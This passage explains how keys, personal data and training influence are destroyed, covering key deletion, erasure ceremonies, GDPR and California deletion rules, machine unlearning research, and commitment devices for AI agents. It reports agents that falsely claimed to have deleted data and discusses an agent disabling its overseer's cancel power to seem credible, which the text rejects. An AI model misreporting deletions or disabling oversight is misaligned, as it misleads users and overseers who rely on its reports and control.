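Nobody can use the key during this period, so the wait is also a last test for forgotten dependencies. AWS customers can set an alarm that goes off when a program tries to use a key awaiting deletion. On Azure, a user with the right permission can permanently erase a deleted key before the period ends, unless the customer has turned on purge protection.

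The wait can also help an intruder. A company with an intruder in its network can disable an ordinary Amazon key immediately, but can't destroy it in less than a week. During that time, an intruder with enough permissions could cancel the deletion and enable the key again.

An agent must not report a scheduled deletion as a completed one. It should give the date the key will be deleted, and someone should check after that date that the key is gone. One way to check is to encrypt a harmless file with the key beforehand and try to open it afterwards. If the file opens, the key still exists, but a failure to open it shows only that this way of using the key no longer works.

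The company should also keep a record of the destruction. Barker and Barker point out that if a copy of a supposedly destroyed key later turns up, a record of the key's identifier, type and period of use can help the owner work out which data is at risk. The record can also include who approved the destruction, when it happened and which locations the agent checked, but it must not contain the key.

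### Ceremonies in which one honest participant is enough

The 12 locations are a problem because the key has to be erased from every one of them. Cryptographers who set up proof systems can instead use a multi-party ceremony, in which the secret is gone if even one participant destroys their part of it.

A common design works as follows. The participants take turns. Each picks a random number, uses it to transform the public parameters, publishes a proof of having done so correctly, and destroys the number. After n participants, the secret behind the parameters is

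s = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ,

where x₁ is the first participant's number, x₂ the second's, and so on. Nobody ever computes s itself. To reconstruct it from the participants' numbers, a forger needs all of them, because without any one of them s could still be anything.

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides the details of payments, held its first ceremony in 2016 with six participants. Anyone who recovered the secret could have counterfeited coins undetected. Zcash's later Powers of Tau ceremony had 87 participants. The Ethereum blockchain's KZG ceremony in 2023 collected 141,416 contributions, though one person could have made more than one.

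If each of six participants independently has a 50% chance of keeping their number, the chance that all six numbers survive is 1 in 64. With 87 participants, the chance that all the numbers survive is about 1 in 10,000, even if each participant has a 90% chance of keeping theirs. A forger would still have to collect them. Both chances are higher if the participants can fail together, for example because they all run the same faulty software.

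A ceremony also can't fix a mistake in the system's mathematics. The transcript of Zcash's 2016 ceremony contained extra values that would have let a forger make counterfeit coins without the secret, even if all six participants had destroyed their shares of it. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the flaw in March 2018, and an upgrade that October removed it.

### Proving the destruction to somebody else

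Someone who took part in a ceremony and destroyed their own number doesn't have to trust the other participants, but everyone else has to trust that at least one participant destroyed theirs. With an ordinary key, outsiders have to trust the owner, because no inspection can show that a copy doesn't exist. A company can show a customer an empty folder, a signed certificate or a video of a shredded drive, but it could have copied the key beforehand. Secure hardware can reduce the problem if keys can't be exported from it, but the customer then has to trust the hardware.

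*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) shows how a small device can prove that it has wiped its memory. If the device has 100 kilobytes of writable memory, the verifier sends it 100 kilobytes of random data. The device must return a short code computed from all of that data, using the last part of the data as the key. It therefore can't start the calculation until all the data has arrived, and it can only store that much data by overwriting what was in its memory before.

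The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has.
- Nobody has altered the hardware.
- The device can't communicate with a helper during the test, since a helper could store the random data or compute the answer for it.

These assumptions can be reasonable for a sensor on a workbench, but they fail for a cloud server, which has a network connection and storage whose size the customer can't check. Even a perfect proof covers only one device at one moment, and the owner could have copied the key to another device the day before.

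Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) describes a scheme in which the recipient of an encrypted message can prove that they deleted it. The sender encodes the message in quantum particles. Some carry information needed to read it, while others are prepared differently and serve as checks. The recipient doesn't know which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the way that suits the checks, which destroys the information in the others, and sends back the results. If the results for the check particles are correct, the sender knows that the recipient can no longer read the message, even if they later get the key and have unlimited computing power.

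The recipient must not have the key before the deletion, because anyone who has it can read and copy the message. The sender also needs equipment to prepare quantum states, and the recipient has to store them until deletion. The scheme can't certify the deletion of a key that already exists as ordinary bits, which is the kind companies want to retire today.

### Losing too much, or too little

If a company destroys a key too early, it loses the data as well. Barker and Barker consider it prudent to keep backup copies of decryption keys until nobody needs the underlying information. A strain of malware called VECT destroys data this way. Its sellers market it as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but it discards the keys for any file over 131 kilobytes. Check Point Research found that victims who pay still can't recover those files, according to an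 article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

The opposite mistake is to keep a copy for safety. Barker and Barker acknowledge that another copy protects against loss but gives a thief another target. Before the key is retired, its owner can reasonably accept that risk. After a cryptographic erase, a secret copy is worse than openly keeping the key, because a company that believes the key is gone may sell the drives instead of continuing to guard the encrypted files.

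### When someone breaks the cipher later

A cryptographic erase destroys the key but leaves the encrypted data in place, and anyone who copied that data can keep it and wait for a better attack. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard explain that recovering the data without the key is as hard as breaking the key or the encryption method, whichever is easier.

A further weakness of RSA is that its public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who can factor that number can calculate the private key. Factoring it takes an enormous amount of computation. Companies often encrypt a file with a symmetric key and then encrypt that key with an RSA public key. If they later destroy the RSA private key, the file stays unreadable only as long as nobody can factor the number.

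In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys for old 1024-bit RSA with less computation. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold reduction in computation. Of the two attacks, only factoring can reveal a file that was erased by destroying its key.

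In September 2026, the engineer Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs) and factored an 896-bit RSA number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computation (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The standard formula for the best conventional factoring method suggests that a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work, or about 900 GPU-years. A government or a large company could afford to run 900 GPUs for a year. Files that a company "erased" years ago by destroying a 1024-bit RSA key may therefore be readable again to anyone who kept copies and is willing to pay for the computation.

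Longer RSA keys are safe from this attack for now. But NIST rates 2048-bit RSA at 112 bits of security strength, below the 128 bits of a sound symmetric cipher with a 128-bit key. Quantum computers also threaten RSA. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimated number of quantum bits needed to break 2048-bit RSA fell from tens of millions several years ago to 100,000 by February 2026, and then to 10,000. Symmetric encryption has held up better. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but the attack works only on a weakened version with fewer rounds of scrambling.

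On 2 December 2026 US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. The agencies have not named the affected algorithms, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) relays unconfirmed suggestions that they include a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. If they do, this matters for forward secrecy too, because many connections use elliptic curves to agree on their temporary keys. An eavesdropper who recorded such a session could work out its key from the recording, even though both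 computers had deleted their copies.

Switching to quantum-resistant algorithms protects data that a company encrypts afterwards, but not encrypted files that someone has already copied. An agent carrying out a cryptographic erase should therefore check every algorithm that protects the data, including those that encrypt other keys, and also delete the encrypted files wherever it can reach them. If it can't reach some copies and one of the algorithms is weak, it should tell the company that the data may become readable again, rather than report it as permanently erased.

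## Carrying out deletion and unlearning requests

A company decides for itself what to destroy when it retires an encryption key, but when a person asks it to erase their data, the law determines whether it must delete the data, may refuse or must keep it. An agent that handles these requests can therefore fail either by leaving data it should have deleted or by destroying records that a court needs.

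### What the law requires and what it forbids

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data on any of six grounds:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws their consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person successfully objects to the use, or objects to direct marketing.
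- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the organisation to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The organisation can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving or research that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. It normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if it tells the person about the delay.

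In 2025, 32 European regulators examined how organisations apply these rules, and 764 organisations responded. The European Data Protection Board's resulting report, *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), rates compliance as "average". The sample isn't representative, since each regulator chose whom to contact and many organisations could decline to answer. But an agent could easily repeat several of the mistakes. Some organisations closed a person's account but kept the data behind it. One assumed that requests didn't cover emails. Others masked part of a record and called it anonymous. Half of the regulators raised concerns about backups. Most of the organisations had received no requests in the previous two years, so any procedures they had were largely untried.

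Under its Delete Act, California has built a central system for sending deletion requests to data brokers, companies that sell information about people they don't deal with directly. A resident files one request on the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which reaches more than 650 registered brokers, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August 2026, and by early October more than 550,000 people had signed up. Of these people, 99% had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. These figures come from the brokers' own reports.

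CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* sets out what a broker must do. It must download new requests at least every 45 days. Each email address or phone number in them is hashed, or turned into a scrambled code. The broker hashes its own records the same way and looks for matches. When it finds one, it must delete all data about the person that isn't exempt, including inferences, and tell its contractors to do the same. If an identifier matches several people, the broker only has to stop selling their data. A broker that misses the deadline may owe $200 per consumer per day. In August, CalPrivacy (2026) fined a Boston broker, Cybba, $52,400 for failing to register and ordered it to use the platform.

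Brokers also have to keep a short list of the people who asked for deletion, since they might otherwise buy the same data again and resell it. Even a hashed list of phone numbers needs protection, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and anyone who knows the hashing rules can hash them all and see which are on the list.

Other rules forbid deletion. Tax law often requires a business to keep invoices for years. In American litigation, a party must suspend its routine deletion and put a "litigation hold" on relevant documents. This duty begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, so an agent may have to keep documents even when it finds no lawsuit or court order.

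### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for copies of their work, but OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it, so possible evidence was disappearing. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say that it would. On 13 May the *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

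OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she declined within days. She considered it too early to weigh the burden of the order against its benefits, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. He reasoned that some users might want to delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

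The order covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most OpenAI API customers, as the company explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025). It did not affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their data. When someone with an ordinary account deleted a conversation that June, it disappeared from their view, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

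The order also raised a GDPR question for European users. The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify on its own. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims instead. The parties' eventual agreement avoided the question.

The court approved that agreement on 9 October 2025, in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The stipulation ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the preservation order began. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked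 to certain websites the publishers had named. The general duty to preserve evidence stayed in force. Later in October, OpenAI told users that it would continue to store some data from April to September 2025, and gave no date for deleting it.

The publishers later obtained other logs. In December 2025 Wang refused to reconsider an order for 20 million de-identified conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

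In July 2026 the publishers, filing jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations. This is one side's account, in a heavily redacted filing. Wang asked both sides to propose a timetable for their arguments (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). On 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

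Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. An agent needs the same controls. If it can only delete everything or nothing, a hold on part of a person's data forces it to either break the hold or ignore the rest of the request.

### How an agent should handle a request

Suppose Ana, a former customer, asks an online shop to erase everything it holds about her, and the shop gives the task to an agent.

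The agent first confirms that the request comes from Ana. An impostor could use a deletion request to destroy her account or to remove evidence of a fraud against her. The check should collect as little new data as possible. A link sent to the email address on file is often enough, and a scan of her passport would add to the data the shop has to erase. DROP, for example, stores only the result of its residency check. While the agent looks into the request, it can stop the shop from using Ana's data without deleting any of it.

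Next, the agent has to find the data. Her name may be misspelled in one system and missing from another, so it also searches for her email address, phone number, customer number and device identifiers. It looks in the live databases, backups, logs, staff inboxes and contractors' systems. Search indexes are easy to miss. Many AI search tools store each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, often alongside a copy of the text. If the agent deletes only the original document, the embedding and the copy can stay in the index.

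The agent should also check its own memory, which may hold notes from earlier conversations with Ana, saved summaries and cached search results. The transcript of the deletion task also contains every identifier the agent searched for. The agent needs those identifiers to finish the job, so it should clear the transcript last.

Before deleting anything, the agent checks the data it has found against the shop's list of legal holds and its retention schedule. The EDPB found that some organisations apply the exceptions automatically instead of assessing each case. A hold on emails about a disputed payment doesn't justify keeping Ana's browsing history, so the agent should move the emails to restricted storage and delete the history. If the shop has no list of holds, the agent should ask its legal team, because a threatened lawsuit may not appear in any database.

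The agent should delete the data at its source before clearing the copies, or a nightly synchronisation may put the record back. The European Data Protection Board accepts that editing backups isn't always advisable, since a company may need them intact after a ransomware attack. A company that leaves its backups unedited should keep track of erasure requests and repeat the deletions whenever it restores a backup. European regulators have not settled how long erased data may lawfully stay in backups. A shop that encrypts each customer's records with a separate key can avoid much of the problem by destroying the key of a customer who requests erasure.

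The agent tests the result by trying to get the data back. It repeats its searches, asks the shop's chatbot about Ana, and has someone restore a backup on an isolated machine to see whether running the deletion again removes her data. The shop can also test the process with an invented customer. It creates the record, gives it a few weeks to spread into logs, indexes and backups, and then submits a deletion request. Testers can then search for the invented details without keeping any of Ana's. Some organisations in the EDPB's review already send their staff fake requests as part of training.

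Finally, the agent reports what it did. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that claimed to have deleted information people could still reach. A claim like that would have misled Ana. If the shop's backups expire after 35 days, a truthful report on her request might contain the following.

| Location | Action | What remains | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database and search index | Deleted, and searches find nothing | Nothing | Not applicable |
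| Invoices | Moved to restricted storage | Name, address and purchases | End of the period set by tax law |
| Emails about a disputed payment | Kept under a legal hold | The emails | Release of the hold, with a review in three months |
| Backups | Left intact, with deletion repeated after any restoration | A full copy | 35 days from now |
| Delivery contractor | Instructed to delete | Unknown | Contractor's reply, due in two weeks |
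| List of people not to contact | Added a hashed email address | The hashed address | As long as the shop sends marketing |

The agent should send this report before it clears its notes, and the shop should assign somebody to check the remaining dates. Otherwise the emails may stay in restricted storage for years after the hold ends.

### Removing data from a trained model

The shop may also have trained a model on its customers' messages. Deleting Ana's messages from the database doesn't change that model. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Ideally, the result is the model the shop would have had if it had never used Ana's messages.

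The surest way is to take her messages out of the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The shop also has to remove any copies, such as replies that quote her, and replace any other models derived from the old one. Retraining may take minutes for a small classifier, but it can cost tens of millions of dollars or more for a large language model.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method in their 2021 paper *Machine Unlearning*. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

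1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and record which shard contains each item.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. To make a prediction, run all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove an item, return to the copy saved just before the model first saw it, and retrain that model without the item.

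With 20 equal shards, a single request requires retraining one model on 5% of the data. The saved copies reduce the work further, by up to a third on average.

The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If ten requests fall on shards at random, the chance that they all miss a particular shard is (19/20)¹⁰, or about 0.60. The expected number of shards they touch is therefore

20 × (1 − 0.60) = 8,

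so the shop has to retrain on about 40% of the data. Fifty requests would touch between 18 and 19 shards, or 92% of the data, and at that point the shop might as well retrain everything. The calculation also assumes that each person's data is in one shard. If the shop scatters Ana's messages across all 20, her request alone requires full retraining, so it should assign data to shards by customer.

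In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, SISA made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. SISA is a poor fit for chatbots. If a company split its training text among 20 language models, each would be much weaker than one trained on all the text, and the company would have to run all 20 to produce each answer.

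### Certified removal

Another approach is to adjust the existing model and prove that the result is close to what retraining would have produced. Guo and colleagues defined this formally in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, published in 2020. Training involves random choices, so the definition compares probabilities. Let A be the training algorithm, D the original data, x the item to remove and M the removal procedure. M provides ε-certified removal if, for every D, every x in D and every set T of possible models,

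e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

The numerator is the probability of getting a model in T by training on everything and then removing x, and the denominator is the probability of getting one by training without x. If ε is 0, the two procedures produce the same models with the same probabilities. If ε is 0.1, no result is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. Someone who initially thinks the shop was equally likely to have retrained without Ana's data or removed the data afterwards can become at most 52.5% confident of either by inspecting the model.

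Guo and colleagues achieved this for simple models such as logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs. Their procedure estimates how far the removed item shifted the weights and moves them back in a single step. This leaves a small error that could reveal something about the item, so they hide it by adding random noise during the original training. The errors add up with each removal, and the shop has to retrain the model once they reach a set limit.

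The proof requires a training problem with a single best solution, and training a large neural network isn't such a problem. Guo and colleagues could still apply the method to a network's final layer if the earlier layers were trained on other data that nobody needed to remove. The guarantee doesn't cover a chatbot whose whole network was trained on customers' messages.

### Whether approximate unlearning removes information

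For large language models, developers mostly use approximate methods, which adjust the weights without guaranteeing removal. They typically collect a "forget set" of text to remove and a "retain set" of text the model should still handle well. They run training in reverse on the forget set, which makes its text less probable, while training normally on the retain set. They stop when the model no longer answers questions about the forget set. Other methods disrupt the model's internal activity whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject.

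Three benchmarks from 2024, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, gave researchers common tasks for comparing these methods, such as forgetting invented authors or hazardous science. They measured forgetting largely by the model's answers or the probabilities it gave to particular texts. But a model can stop giving an answer while the information remains in its weights, so later researchers tried to recover it.

Compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by quantising it, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values (only 16 at four bits per weight). In a 2025 conference paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues quantised models that had undergone unlearning. Where the unlearning method also tried to keep the model useful, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge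 they should have lost. After four-bit quantisation, they retained 83%.

This happens because such methods change the weights only slightly. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both numbers round to 0.5, so the change is lost. Since rounding adds no information about the forgotten text, the knowledge that returns must have still been in the weights. A shop could also reverse its own unlearning by accident if it tested the full model and then gave customers a compressed one.

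Recovery by brief retraining is harder to interpret, because a model retrained on the forgotten text may just learn it again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. It couldn't have learned the tested facts from the retraining, so unlearning had left most of them in place.

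*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) examines dangerous capabilities using 11 kinds of attack, some through prompts and some through changes to the model itself. Sixteen steps of further training, a tiny amount compared with the original training, could undo state-of-the-art unlearning.

Leaving the data out from the start works much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. But they could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt, so filtering the training data would not stop a chatbot from repeating something about Ana that it found through a web search.

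*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) may offer a middle course. Its method suppresses the unwanted knowledge, damages a copy of the weights with random noise, and trains the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model. In tests with small models, this was nearly as robust as full retraining on filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation. That is an improvement, but it still takes too much computation to repeat for every customer.

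Most of these experiments involve unlearning books, news or whole fields of knowledge, while Ana's request covers only a few messages. The model may have memorised little of them, which would leave little to recover. But it would then fail questions about her even without unlearning, so a failed question is weak evidence that unlearning worked. If the model reveals none of Ana's data in the agent's tests after approximate unlearning, the agent can truthfully report that result, but it shouldn't report that the shop has erased her data from the model.

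### What counts as honouring the request

Some regulators and researchers think deleting the records is enough. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights only describe relations between fragments of words. On this view, Ana can demand that the shop delete her messages and stop its chatbot from disclosing her details, but she has no claim over the weights.

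Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board declined to treat all models as anonymous. It said that whether a model is anonymous depends partly on how likely it is that somebody could extract personal data from it. Since 2025, California's privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it.

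If the shop's model can produce Ana's phone number, the shop arguably still has the number even after deleting it from its database, which is a reason to change the weights or delete the model. Deleting a model, the stricter remedy, has a precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete models it had developed with its users' photos. But the commission was punishing Everalbum for deceiving its users, and ordering a company to discard a large model because one person asked for erasure would be far more drastic. Changing the weights may not achieve what Ana wants. Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing particular training data doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing similar content, since it can draw on other sources or infer the same facts.

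Filtering the outputs deals with that problem directly. It is cheap, takes effect at once and works regardless of where the model got the information. If Ana mainly wants to stop strangers from learning her address through the chatbot, a filter may help her more than months of retraining. But the data stays in the model, so an employee can expose it by switching the filter off, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. Filters can also affect the wrong people. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer, a name that many people share.

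A filter is therefore a sensible first step, but it can't satisfy a request that requires permanent erasure. The shop should immediately delete the records it is free to delete and filter the chatbot's answers. It should then leave Ana's messages out of the next training run, and delete the old model and its backups once the new one is in use. If the shop retrains every six months, it can tell her when to expect that, though a regulator might still find six months too long. If the shop has published the model's weights, it can't promise her a date, because other people have copies that it can't delete.

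## Making a commitment that others can believe

Ana has to take the shop's word that it will delete the old model in six months, unless something holds the shop to its promise. A commitment device, such as a contract, a deposit or fixed code, holds someone to a promise. Many of these devices work by removing the option of going back.

### How fewer options can lead to a better outcome

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller knows it. The buyer says their limit is $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe this, since the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000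 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose a defender holds a piece of land and can retreat only across a single bridge, and a challenger is deciding whether to enter. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each side.

| Outcome | Defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger stays out | 10 | 0 |
| The challenger enters and the defender yields | 2 | 5 |
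| The challenger enters and the defender fights | −2 | −3 |

Once the challenger has entered, the defender gets 2 by yielding and −2 by fighting, so it yields. The challenger can predict this, so it enters and gains 5. The defender could threaten to fight, but both sides know that it would do better by yielding.

If the defender destroys the bridge first, it can't retreat and yielding is worth −5, so fighting is now the better of two bad choices. The challenger expects a fight and stays out, and the defender gets 10. The defender gains 8 by making one of its own options worse. The challenger doesn't have to trust the defender's word, because destroying the bridge has changed what the defender will want to do. The argument assumes that the challenger can still turn back. If it has already bound itself to enter, destroying the bridge guarantees a fight.

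Commitment works here because the two sides' interests partly overlap: both would rather avoid a fight. In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023) studied a subtler kind of commitment, in which a player visibly treats several results as equally good or bad. For instance, a car buyer might treat $20,000 and $22,000 as equally unacceptable in order to draw an offer near $16,000. They found that such commitments help little when the players' interests are completely opposed or completely aligned.

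### What the challenger has to see and believe

Let q be the chance that the challenger fails to see that the bridge is gone. In that case it enters, expecting the defender to yield, and the defender fights and gets −2. On average, destroying the bridge gives the defender

10(1 − q) − 2q = 10 − 12q.

q must be below two thirds for this to exceed the 2 that the defender gets by leaving the bridge alone. A defender that destroys its bridge in secret gives up its retreat for nothing. Halpern and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own kind of commitment, which works only if the other player is likely enough to notice it.

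The challenger also has to believe that the bridge will stay down. Let p be the chance, in the challenger's estimate, that the defender can restore the bridge and use it. Entering is then worth

5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3

to the challenger, which stays out only if p is below three eighths, or 37.5%. Deterrence depends on what the challenger believes. If it wrongly thinks that the defender has a spare bridge, it will enter anyway.

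A commitment that fails to deter is usually worse than none. Suppose the challenger correctly estimates that p is one half, and enters. The defender then retreats half the time and fights half the time, for an average payoff of 0. It would have got 2 by leaving the bridge intact.

### The overseer's power to cancel

Suppose the defender is an AI agent, and a human overseer can cancel its commitments. Cancelling the commitment to fight has the same effect as restoring the bridge, so the commitment deters only if the challenger thinks the chance of cancellation is below three eighths.

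The overseer wants this power in case the agent has made a mistake, but the challenger has no reason to assume that the overseer will use it only for mistakes. After a real entry, cancelling gives the defender's side 2 and going ahead gives it −2, so a sensible overseer would cancel. The more the challenger expects the overseer to be sensible, the closer p gets to 100% and the less believable the agent's threat becomes.

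*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, points out that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate threats to AI. Its example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. People would have had little chance to stop the system once it was triggered.

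An override may also give less protection than it seems to. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system and did not intervene.

An agent must not resolve this conflict by making itself impossible to stop. Disabling its overseer's controls to seem more credible would undermine human oversight, whatever the agent gained in the negotiation. If anyone gives up the power to cancel, it should be the principal.

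### Keeping some control

The simplest solution is for the principal to make the commitment, while the agent only prepares it and carries it out. People then exercise their judgement before the commitment becomes binding, when doing so doesn't weaken its credibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations require the principal's explicit approval before an agent commits to an irreversible or high-value transaction.

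This division of labour can even strengthen the commitment. Schelling imagines someone buying a house for a company whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, so the buyer can't offer more. An AI agent can usually reach its principal quickly, so the seller can tell the agent to ask for more money. To get the same advantage, the principal would have to make itself unavailable until the deadline.

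Stopping an agent need not release its principal from the commitments the agent has made. If a supplier's agent gives a delivery guarantee by mistake, the overseer can switch the agent off, but the supplier may still owe the buyer the goods or compensation. So people keep full control of the agent, and the buyer can still rely on the guarantee.

The law already does this in part. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, revoking an agent's authority doesn't automatically free the principal. A principal who has presented the agent as authorised stays bound to third parties who deal with the agent in good faith and haven't heard about the revocation. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he remained bound to a trader who didn't know. An AI agent could make many deals before everyone learned of its revocation, so *Law at the Speed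 of AI* proposes a system that sends the revocation straight to the other parties' software, which then refuses to deal with the agent.

A principal can also limit what the agent may commit to and for how long. A supplier could let its agent guarantee single orders of up to $50,000, with each guarantee expiring on Friday. The overseer can accept being unable to cancel such a guarantee, since the supplier knows the most it can lose. An expiry date is less useful for deterrence, because if the defender is going to rebuild its bridge in a month, a patient challenger will wait until then.

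Finally, the overseer can publish the conditions under which it will cancel and promise not to cancel otherwise. The conditions should cover errors, such as a false alarm or an agent exceeding its authority, but not second thoughts about the cost of fighting. If the challenger thinks a real entry has a 20% chance of meeting the conditions, entering is worth 8 × 0.2 − 3 = −1.4, so it stays out. But after a real entry the overseer will be tempted to interpret the conditions broadly, so the challenger is more likely to believe the promise if an independent arbitrator applies them.

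A published rule is no use if the agent doesn't follow it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, had six models act as a team's shared assistant. The assistant made a promise to one person, such as to book a room once the agenda was final, and somebody later tried to cancel it. Only the person owed the promise, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, had the right to cancel it. When the operator had stated no policy, two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs because an ordinary colleague told them to. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to make the opposite mistake, carrying out the promise in 69% of runs after the person owed it had cancelled.

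A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel largely fixed the larger models' mistake. Having the agent keep its own list of commitments stopped the opposite mistake in four of the five models that Wei and colleagues tested with it. A company that wants others to rely on its agent's promises should probably give the agent both.

### Deposits, contracts and reputation

Destroying the bridge lowers the value of yielding by 7, from 2 to −5. Any reduction greater than 4 would make the defender prefer fighting. The defender could instead leave a deposit worth 5 with a third party, who keeps it if the defender yields. Yielding would then be worth −3, so the defender would fight if challenged, and the challenger would stay out.

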